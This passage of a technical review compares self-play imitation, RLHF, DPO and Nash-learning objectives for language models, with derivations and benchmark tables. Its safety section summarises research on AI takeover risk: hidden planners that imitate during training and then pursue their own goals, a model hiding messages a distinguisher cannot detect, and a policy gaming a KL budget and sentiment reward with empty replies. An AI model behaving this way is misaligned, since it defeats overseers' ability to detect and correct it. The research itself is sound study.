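$$\max_{r}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[g\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\Big)-\psi(r)\Big]$$

The expression inside $g$ is the average reward of the demonstrations minus that of the policy's answers. The reward player maximises this gap, and the policy minimises it. The *link function* $g$ is increasing, and the *regulariser* $\psi$ penalises extreme rewards.

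For a given policy, the largest gap that a reward can produce measures how easily the policy can be told apart from the data, so it is a distance between the two. $g$ and $\psi$ determine which distance. In the simplest case, $g(t)=t$ and rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. The reward that maximizes the gap is then $R$ for every answer that is more common in the data than in the policy, and $-R$ for every answer that is less common. If the data split 90/10 between two answers and the policy splits 60/40, the gap is $0.3R+0.3R=0.6R$. In general, it is $2R$ times the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

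| Method | Link $g(t)$ | Regulariser | Distance minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN with a linear loss | $t$ | Limit on the size of $r$ | Total variation |
| SPIN | $-\log(1+e^{-t})$ | Limit on the size of $r$ | KL divergence |
| GAIL | $t$ | A convex function of $r$ | Jensen–Shannon |
| IQ-Learn | $t$ | Average $r^2$ on the expert's data | $\chi^2$ |
| LS-IQ and SPIF | $t$ | Average $r^2$ on both kinds of data | $\chi^2$ to a mixture |

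IQ-Learn and LS-IQ are imitation methods from reinforcement learning, and SPIF is a new method from Li and colleagues. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint, and the $\chi^2$ divergence is based on squared differences. All of these distances are zero when the policy matches the data, so every method in the table has the same target.

The entry for SPIN needs some care. Li and colleagues derive it from a sequence of exact rounds, in which

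$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\theta_{t+1}})\le\Big(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\theta_t})$$

At $\lambda=5$ the divergence shrinks by at least a fifth in each round. But the proof requires $\lambda\ge1$, and Chen and colleagues mostly used 0.1. For a single round, they derive a Jensen–Shannon divergence, as for a GAN. SPIN minimises a distance to the data in both cases, but the distance is different for a single round than for many.

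With a linear link, exact updates and a flexible enough model, the average of the policies from $K$ rounds is guaranteed to approach the game's equilibrium, with an error of at most a constant times $R^2/\sqrt{K}$, where $R$ is the limit on the size of the rewards. SPIN sets no such limit, so the error can be arbitrarily large. Even with a limit, the guarantee would be weak after three or four rounds, and it would apply to the average of the policies, but developers keep only the last one.

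### SPIF and bounded rewards

Li and colleagues designed SPIF to keep $R$ small. Its regulariser, which they adapted from LS-IQ, has a strength $c$ and leads to the best reward

$$r^*(x,y)=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. Consider an answer that makes up half the data but that the model gives once in 10,000 tries. SPIN's best score for it is $\ln 5000\approx8.5$, and would keep growing if the model gave the answer even less often. In SPIF its reward is just under $1/c$ and can hardly grow any further.

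As in SPIN, the model itself supplies the reward, through $r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log(p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x))$. The main part of the loss is a pair of squared errors:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\big(r_\theta(x,y)-\tfrac1c\big)^2\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_{\theta_t}}\Big[\big(r_\theta(x,y')+\tfrac1c\big)^2\Big]$$

Another term penalises changes from the old model. The target reward is $1/c$ for demonstrations and $-1/c$ for the old model's answers, so pushing a reward past its target doesn't improve the objective. Once the model matches the data, both errors are averaged over the same distribution. The two targets then cancel, so the best reward is zero everywhere and the model stays unchanged.

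During training, the size of SPIN's gradient, which determines how strongly each step changes the model, began near 10,000 and collapsed to about 0.0001. SPIF's stayed mostly between 10 and 100. Li and colleagues trained three models for three rounds on 50,000 UltraChat examples and tested them on ARC-Challenge (science questions), MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande (both common sense). Averaging the four scores gives:

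| Training | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.24 | 63.16 | 72.91 |
| SFT | 64.88 | 64.30 | 73.29 |
| SPIN | 64.78 | 64.47 | 73.35 |
| SPACE | 65.70 | 64.81 | 73.62 |
| SPIF | 66.67 | 65.53 | 74.02 |

SPIF has the best average for each model, but it leads SFT by only 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points. SPIN and SFT are practically tied. The self-play methods did somewhat better on GSM8K, where Qwen3-4B scored 85.67 after SFT, 86.31 after SPIN and 88.55 after SPIF. When Li and colleagues continued SPIF on this model for six rounds, its average levelled off after the third.

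The choice of data may explain part of this. Qwen3 is much newer than the models that generated UltraChat, and its responses may often be as good as the demonstrations. Li and colleagues point out that the training signal is then ambiguous or wrong, because the demonstration is still labeled as the better response. A bounded reward limits the damage from each wrong label but does not identify which labels are wrong.

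### Repairs for unstable training

Other researchers have also found SPIN unstable. One experiment in *SPACE* applied SPIN to Mistral-7B, a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned. The model's average score on ten tests was 48.42 before training and 48.51, 47.82, 49.33, 48.61 and 48.57 after successive rounds of SPIN.

The explanation in *SPACE* is that the gap between the model's answers and the demonstrations vanishes. In the extreme case where an answer and its demonstration are identical, the two terms in SPIN's loss cancel and the loss is $\log 2$ for every possible model, so it gives training no direction. But when only the distributions match, most pairs still differ, and the symmetry argument shows that the logistic loss is lowest when the model stays as it is. A more likely problem is that the useful signal becomes small compared with the noise from sampling one answer per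 prompt. Overshooting at a low $\lambda$ could add to the problem.

A second fault, which is easier to demonstrate, is that SPIN's loss depends only on the difference between the reward for the demonstration and the reward for the model's own answer. The loss can therefore fall while both rewards fall, as long as the reward for the model's own answer falls faster. This happened in the *SPACE* experiments, where SPIN made the demonstrations less likely than they were at the start of the round.

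SPACE, the method, replaces the comparison with a separate classification of each answer as real or generated, a technique known as *noise-contrastive estimation*. With equal numbers of both kinds, its loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}\right)+\log\sigma\left(-\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

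where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Lowering the probability of a demonstration now always raises its part of the loss. In the same experiment the average rose in every round, from 48.42 to 52.43. The stopping point has not moved. Two theorems in *SPACE* prove that the loss is lowest when the model equals the data distribution, and that a model which has reached this point stays there.

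Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, point to another mismatch. SPIN rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under the old model, whereas the answers a model gives depend on how likely they are now. In nearly half of the training pairs they examined, the demonstration had the higher reward but the lower probability. Their method, T-SPIN, drops the reference model and adds a third answer $y_0$, written by the model as it was before the first round:

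$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

T-SPIN's second term rewards the model for ranking its recent answers above its original ones, so a training signal remains even when the recent answers are as good as the demonstrations. Starting from the fine-tuned Zephyr model, T-SPIN raised the average score on ten tests from 38.56 to 43.47 in five rounds, while SPIN peaked at 41.14 in the third. Without the second term, T-SPIN reached only 41.79. Nearly nine tenths of T-SPIN's gain came from GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The IFEval score rose from 2.76 to 31.08.

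Dropping the reference model also changes where training stops. If one ignores the second term, which has a weight of only 0.1, the algebra used for SPIN gives a policy proportional to $p_{\text{data}}^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. T-SPIN's target is therefore flatter than the data distribution. With $\alpha=1$, as in the experiments, a 90/10 split in the data would become 75/25. The demonstrations are still the only outside information about which answers are good, and Wang and colleagues list the fixed set of demonstrations as a limitation.

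Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, tried to steady SPIN by tying it to its past. They noticed that SPIN's released code already does some of this, because it takes the losing answers from the two latest models instead of only the latest. Their version adds a KL penalty towards the starting model, which amounts to using the reference model

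$$p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,p_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

They chose $\alpha=0.95$ because below 0.8 the model stayed so close to its starting point that its scores hardly rose. In three rounds with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the leaderboard average reached 47.60 with losing answers from two past models and 46.69 with answers from the latest alone. They also tried *fictitious play*, an older game-theory idea where the opponent is a mixture of all past versions, and called the results promising. The differences are small and come from one small model. The penalty moves the stopping point to a blend of the data and the starting model, but at $\alpha=0.95$ and $\lambda\le1$ the data account for at least 95% of the exponent in that blend.

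### Why SPIN can beat supervised fine-tuning

SFT and SPIN have the same optimum, so it seems odd that SPIN could improve a model that had already been through SFT on the same data. The first step of a round makes it odder still. At that moment the new model equals the old one, and SPIN's gradient is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

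The second part averages to zero over all the answers the model might give, because their probabilities always add up to one. This leaves the SFT gradient multiplied by a constant. With unlimited samples, SPIN would therefore start in exactly the same direction as SFT.

However, UltraChat has only one demonstration per prompt, and the SFT loss on such a dataset is lowest for a model that has memorised every demonstration. With SPIN's loss, a demonstration's influence weakens before the model has memorised it. Once the demonstration scores three points higher than the model's answer, the pair has only about a tenth of the influence it had at the start of the round. The two responses also tend to have much in common because they answer the same prompt. Their shared features largely cancel in the gradient, so more of the training goes into the differences.

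The model's own answers also show where it goes wrong. SFT on the Southampton demonstration raises the probability of admitting ignorance, but it lowers the probability of the invented percentages only indirectly, because they never appear in the training data. The model is likely to produce those percentages, so SPIN samples them and trains against them. Once they become rare, the next round samples whatever mistakes have replaced them.

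Experiments support this account. Chen and colleagues trained for several more passes on the answers from the first round, and the scores levelled off below those of a second round with fresh answers. *SPACE* repeated the test with its own loss and found the same. Generating three answers per prompt instead of one raised SPACE's average after the first round from 50.18 to 51.25. By the third round both versions averaged 51.83, so extra samples of the model's mistakes mainly sped up early progress.

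The size of the advantage over SFT is uncertain because the baseline results differ. When Chen and colleagues trained the fine-tuned Zephyr model further with SFT on UltraChat200k, its GSM8K score fell from 26.76 to 25.85 and its leaderboard average from 58.14 to 57.23. Wang and colleagues report that SFT on the same dataset raised the same model's GSM8K score from 25.85 to 42.25, well above SPIN's best score of 36.62. Differences in training settings probably explain the discrepancy, which suggests that part of SPIN's original lead came from a weak baseline. On the ten tests Wang and colleagues used, with 50,000 demonstrations for each method, SFT averaged 40.65, two rounds of SPIN averaged 39.84, and two rounds of T-SPIN averaged 42.56. These results and the near tie reported by Li and colleagues suggest that self-play on demonstrations can beat SFT, but that the original SPIN loss does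 not do so reliably.

The advantage should also shrink as the model improves, because fewer of its answers are wrong. *Token-Level Self-Play with Importance-Aware Guidance for Large Language Models* observes that the rejected answers then contain more and more good text, which SPIN penalises along with the rest. Its method, SWIFT, uses a stronger teacher model to estimate how much each token should count. SWIFT outperformed existing alignment methods on a range of benchmarks, but the teacher's estimates add information about quality that the demonstrations do not contain.

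## How imitation differs from alignment to preferences

An imitation objective depends on how often people write each response, while a preference objective depends on which of two responses a judge prefers. Suppose that 70% of the replies to a question on a technical forum are "Have you tried restarting it?" and 30% explain the actual fix, which readers prefer nine times out of ten. A model that imitates these replies perfectly suggests a restart 70% of the time. A model can estimate that share to within about nine percentage points from 100 replies, and to within a tenth of a point from a million. More data of the same kind therefore brings the model closer to 70%, regardless of what readers prefer.

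The imitation loss does not depend on how much an error matters. Suppose a demonstrated summary contains the sentence "The company lost $3 million". One model gives "lost" a probability of 80% and "shed" 20%, while another gives "lost" 80% and "made" 20%. Both have a loss of 0.22 on that word. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives this as one reason why maximising the likelihood of human-written text differs from producing text that people rate highly. Another is that the loss rewards the model for assigning probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones. In its experiments, people preferred summaries from models trained on human comparisons over the human-written summaries in the dataset, whereas a perfect imitator would only have tied with them. At 6.7 billion parameters, differences in summary length explained about a third of the lead over supervised learning.

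*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) found that reinforcement learning on comparisons was more efficient than supervised learning on demonstrations, but only after the model's summaries had passed a quality threshold. This fits the usual practice of doing supervised fine-tuning before RLHF.

### Forward and reverse KL

Imitation through SFT minimises *forward KL*, the divergence from the target to the model, averaged over the target's responses, while preference training usually minimises *reverse KL*, which runs from the model to the target and is averaged over the model's responses. The direction matters only when the model can't match the target exactly or training ends early.

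Suppose half the letters in a dataset open with "Dear Sir" and close with "Yours faithfully", and the other half open with "Hi Tom" and close with "Cheers". A very simple model has to generate the opening and the closing independently.

| Letter | Data | Lowest forward KL | Lowest reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dear Sir … Yours faithfully | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Hi Tom … Cheers | 50% | 25% | 0% |
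| Dear Sir … Cheers | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Hi Tom … Yours faithfully | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Forward KL becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a letter in the data, so the model has to cover both formal and informal letters, and half of the letters it writes are mixtures that nobody wrote. Reverse KL becomes infinite if the model can write a letter that never occurs in the data, so the model has to write only one kind, and either kind would do equally well.

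Real language models can easily match a closing to an opening, but they fail to capture subtler patterns. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* that forward KL leads such a model to overestimate the probability of rare responses, while reverse KL concentrates it on part of the target.

Concentrating on part of the data doesn't by itself improve the answers. In the earlier example about why summer is warmer than winter, the wrong answer A made up 60% of the data, the partly wrong B 30% and the correct C 10%. A model that could give only one answer and minimised reverse KL to those data would always give A. RLHF concentrates on highly rated answers because its target is the reference model reweighted by the reward.

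### Imitating the chosen responses

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF is itself a form of imitation. Their derivation treats the preferred response in each comparison, $y_w$, as a demonstration. The policy that imitates these responses has the form $\pi_\phi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_\phi)$, which is the RLHF solution with $\beta=1$. Apart from a constant, its SFT loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-r_\phi(x,y_w)+\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

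The sum runs over every possible response, so it is too large to compute. Xiao and colleagues replace the reference model in the sum with a distribution that puts half its probability on the chosen response $y_w$ and half on the rejected response $y_l$. The loss then becomes, again up to a constant, $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, which is the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward model. The reinforcement learning step fits the final policy to $\pi_\phi$ by minimising reverse KL. Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF imitates the distribution of chosen responses.

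However, that replacement changes the result. Suppose the three answers about summer, A, B and C, have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 1 and 2. If pairs of answers are drawn at their data shares and the judge chooses one from each pair, the chosen answers are 47% A, 37% B and 16% C. A model that imitates them exactly produces the same shares. A reward model trained on enough of the same comparisons recovers the scores, and RLHF with $\beta=1$ then produces 28% A, 38% B and 34% C, so the judge's favourite, C, is more common than it is among the chosen answers.

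The experiments support the same conclusion. Xiao and colleagues propose direct imitation learning (DIL), which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to the reference model and lowers that of rejected ones, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and asked GPT-4 to compare its output with the chosen responses in the data. GPT-4 preferred DIL's summaries 60% of the time and its dialogue responses 65% of the time. An exact copy of the chosen responses would have scored 50% with any judge, so either DIL did better than the responses it was supposed to imitate, or GPT-4 rated its output more highly than the original judges would have.

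DPO departs from imitation more visibly. In these experiments, it made the chosen responses less likely, just as SPIN had made demonstrations less likely. On GSM8K, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 46.32 after SFT, 38.67 after DPO and 48.98 after DIL.

Any training that ends at a definite policy can be described as imitation of that policy, so it is more useful to distinguish imitation from alignment to preferences by where the target comes from. The form of the loss is not enough to tell them apart. For example, a participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a forum post, says OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. This training used an imitation loss, but the reviewers' preferences determined which outputs the model imitated.

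### The KL penalty as imitation

Preference training also contains some imitation, because the KL penalty pulls the policy towards a reference model that has itself learned from human text. With the same three answers and scores, RLHF multiplies each reference share by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to one:

| Policy | A (score 0) | B (score 1) | C (score 2) | Average score | KL from reference |
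|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $\beta=5$ | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

At $\beta=5$ the policy still mostly imitates, and at $\beta=0.2$ it almost always gives the response the judge scores highest. The penalty has the most effect on responses that people rarely write. At $\beta=1$, a response that the reference model gives once in a million tries would need a score about 13 points higher than A's to become as common as A. At $\beta=0.2$, it would need a score only 2.7 points higher.

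### When judging is easier than producing

A reward model adds no information to the comparisons that trained it, and neither do new responses sampled from the policy. It is therefore puzzling that RLHF often works better than training the policy on the comparisons directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two approaches end at the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. It also proves that SPIN's updates match those of SFT on average at every step if the loss is linear and each step uses fresh samples.

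They then tested whether the equality holds in practice by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They compared an offline and an online version of DPO, using the same loss, starting model and settings for both. The offline version trained on the original human comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries formed a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the amount of data.

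Swamy and colleagues explain this by a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that recognising a good response can be simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, you can check a route by confirming it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If training finds simple functions more easily, a reward model can learn the check from fewer comparisons than a policy needs to learn the route. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

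Two results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out the best summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online version barely helped, which suggests its advantage didn't come from having more samples.

Swamy and colleagues also tried to remove the gap. When the summaries were only two words long, online training gained about one percentage point at most. In another test, they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written reference summary in the same order. Checking a summary then requires knowing the reference text, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training gave no improvement in this test. The model still had room to improve, because a second pass of offline training helped slightly. These are good tests of the explanation, but they cover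 a single type of task and fairly small models.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out when a separate reward model should help. With unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the best policy. In the reverse case, DPO does at least as well as RLHF.

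With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even when both models are adequate. In one construction, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a suitable reward model can reduce this to roughly $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the reward model needs about a hundredth as many comparisons as DPO for the same error, ignoring constants.

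### The safety case for imitation

A model that outperforms its demonstrators may also do things they would never do. *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. The copycat wouldn't scheme to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place. Christiano found this protection unusually simple and robust, though he rejected the approach.

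Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a similar argument about human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept its extinction if they did. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very poorly, so an advanced imitator should be unlikely to do this.

One reply is that copying human decisions means copying the planning behind them. Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) warns that the model may therefore learn an internal planner. The worry is that finding the best way to reach a goal may be easier to learn than planning with human limits, and the best way may involve seizing power. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model has to fit all its data, in which nobody has planned like that. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording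 of a paper is easy to distinguish from an agent that takes over the world to make sure the paper turns out well.

They also discuss a hidden planner that imitates people during training and pursues its own goals afterwards. During training, the planner's only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating, a job they say "a rock could do". Further training would therefore tend to put the planner's parameters to better use. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive.

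Another advantage of imitation is that a model trained on likelihood can't raise its score by flattering or misleading a judge, because the score is just the probability it gives to existing text. This advantage is weaker in adversarial imitation, where the model is trained to fool a distinguisher. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of a model that produces photos of cat drawings with hidden messages. If the distinguisher can't detect the messages, training won't remove them. But a distinguisher can catch a model that fails to solve Sudoku puzzles, because it can check the solutions.

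The argument about extinction does not rule out ordinary human faults. An exact copy of human writing includes fraud, prejudice and careless advice. Developers can leave these out of the demonstrations, but the protection then depends on somebody's judgment of what counts as a fault.

People also disagree about which kind of imitation makes a model safer. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant said RLHF is less safe than imitation because it moves a model away from what normally happens in the world. Another replied that almost all of these differences already appear with supervised fine-tuning, and saw no important safety property that a model loses when it predicts human demonstrators instead of internet text.

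### Imperfect copies

Christiano rejected the copycat because machines and people have different abilities, so the copy will usually be imperfect. In his example, a person stacks some blocks in three seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. People want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but slow stacking never appears in the person's data, so any chance of it makes the reverse KL from the robot to the person infinite. Knocking the blocks over every time reduces the reverse KL to $\ln 20\approx3.0$ and also maximises the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing.

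Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also by Christiano, proposes that the person should adapt to the machine. The person always completes the task but tries to make it look like the machine's work, while the machine tries to make its work look like the person's. A second AI system tries to tell their work apart. In the block example, the person would learn to stack slowly, and the robot could then copy a successful attempt. The method fails when the person and the machine have no way of doing the task in common, for example if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl.

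*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that imperfect imitation can also weaken the KL penalty in RLHF. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain harmful action, and an imitator takes it 1% of the time. The forward KL from the person to the imitator is only about 0.01, so the imitator is excellent by the standard of imitation. But if it serves as the reference model, the penalty is zero for a policy that behaves the same way, even though that policy's reverse KL to the person is infinite. The safety argument for the penalty requires this reverse KL to be small, but imitation training only keeps the forward KL small.

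Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. In one such explanation, the person behaves normally until some unprecedented event and then does whatever earns the most reward. This predicts normal behaviour until the event occurs, so no amount of data from before the event can count against it. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator must give this explanation at least about a millionth of the total weight. A policy can then follow it for a total KL penalty of at most 20 bits (about 14 nats). More data helps only because simple events that have never happened become rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

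Real language models are not ideal imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the base model Mixtral. A policy built on Mixtral played a teacher, while Mixtral itself wrote the student's replies. The policy had a fixed KL budget for each conversation and earned a reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive.

With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each of its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The policy's first empty replies used much of the budget, but once silence had become a pattern, Mixtral itself predicted more of it, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the policy still used most of its budget on silence, with moderate success. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers behave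 like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat policy in 85% of comparisons, and above the 20-nat policy in 89%.

This is better evidence against optimising a reward near an imperfect copy than against imitation alone. Sampling from the copy rarely produces such behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning searches for it. Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the reference model. It keeps several plausible models of the person, gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns, and uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. If one of these models is accurate, any action the person would never take gets zero probability. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models.

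### The limit on skill

Imitation may also be safe only because it limits what a model can do. In Go, the network that copied experts lost to the one that learned from self-play. Arbital's *Imitation and justification* suggests that a Go program might learn faster if people explained their moves and the program learned to reproduce the explanations too. That could help a model reach the human level sooner, but it would still be imitating human explanations.

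Christiano's answer is to imitate a person who already has help from an AI system. For instance, one system might learn basic movements, and a person could use it to demonstrate a more complex task for the next system to copy. Each copy could help produce better demonstrations, so the limit would rise each round. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, a critique of his wider plan, objects that there seems to be no concrete setup in which all the parts work at once.

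Cohen and colleagues accept that their cautious imitator will have limited skill. They expect that a KL penalty ruling out radically inhuman behaviour will also hold back the most capable systems, and they say their approach offers "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

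## Objectives that reward being preferred

An imitator is limited by its demonstrations, whereas a *preference game* uses none. Two policies answer the same prompt, a judge compares the answers, and each policy's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer:

$$P(\pi\succ\pi'\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

If the judge stands for a population, $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The two payoffs add up to one, so whatever one policy gains the other loses. The solution is the policy with the best worst case:

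$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi'\mid x)$$

The game is symmetric, so no policy can guarantee winning more than half the time. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, there is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

Sometimes one response beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Voting theorists call such a response a *Condorcet winner*. When there is one, the solution is to give that response every time, whether its majorities are 51% or 99%. The correct answer about summer and winter was a Condorcet winner under the original judge.

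### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose a user asks for a note declining a wedding invitation, and the model can write a warm, a brief or a funny one. Three groups of people rank the notes as follows:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Warm | Brief | Funny |
| 35% | Brief | Funny | Warm |
| 25% | Funny | Warm | Brief |

The warm note beats the brief one by 65% to 35%, the brief one beats the funny one by 75% to 25%, and the funny one beats the warm one by 60% to 40%. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No reward model can reproduce this cycle, because it would have to score warm above brief, brief above funny, and funny above warm.

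A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons gives the brief note the top score, because that note wins 55% of its comparisons overall. The reward model predicts that about 52% of people would choose brief over warm, but only 35% do. A language model trained by RLHF with a weak KL penalty would then nearly always write the brief note, and an opponent that always wrote the warm one would beat it 65% of the time.

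The equilibrium is a mixture against which each of the three notes wins half the time. Let $p_W$, $p_B$ and $p_F$ be the probabilities of the warm, brief and funny notes. Against the mixture, the warm note's win rate differs from one half by $0.15\,p_B-0.10\,p_F$, and the brief note's by $0.25\,p_F-0.15\,p_W$. Both differences are zero when the mixture is 50% warm, 20% brief and 30% funny. The brief note, which the reward model scores highest, is therefore the least likely of the three.

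Which note the reward model scores highest also depends on which notes people compared. If funny notes were rare in the data, most comparisons would be between warm and brief notes, and warm notes would get the top score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose instead training a *preference model*, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that the first is preferred. With unlimited data, its estimates don't depend on how often each pair was compared.

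Even without a cycle in the preferences, the policy with the higher average reward can lose most comparisons. Suppose one policy gives an answer with a reward of 10 40% of the time and an answer with a reward of 0 otherwise, while another always gives an answer with a reward of 3. The first has the higher average reward, 4, but wins only 43% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. This matters whenever a policy can't give its best answer every time.

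*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes both pooled human judgments and those of language models as routinely intransitive, meaning they contain cycles. It is harder to establish how much a model loses in practice when its training ignores those cycles.

### Nash learning from human feedback

The method of Munos and colleagues, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), first trains a preference model and then searches for the equilibrium of its game. As in RLHF, a KL penalty discourages both players from leaving the reference model:

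$$J(\pi,\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. At that point the policy is the best response to itself, which gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y\succ\pi^*\mid x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This is the RLHF solution with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself. If the reference model writes each of the three wedding notes a third of the time and $\beta=0.1$, the equilibrium is about 44% warm, 32% brief and 24% funny, which is more even than the unpenalised mixture of 50%, 20% and 30%. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so at $\beta=0.1$ the odds between two responses can differ from the reference model's by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. RLHF has no such limit because its rewards have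 no fixed range.

Munos and colleagues search for this equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD. In each round the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big)$$

With suitable step sizes $\eta$, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. At $\beta=0.1$, this bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 exact rounds.

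For language models, Munos and colleagues replaced the exact rounds with ordinary reinforcement learning steps. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and varied the weight of the reference model in the opponent. They then used the language model PaLM 2 Large to compare these models' summaries with those of a model trained by RLHF.

| Opponent during training | Preferred to the RLHF model |
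|---|---|
| Current policy only | 48.9% |
| 12.5% weight on the reference model | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| Reference model only | 14.8% |

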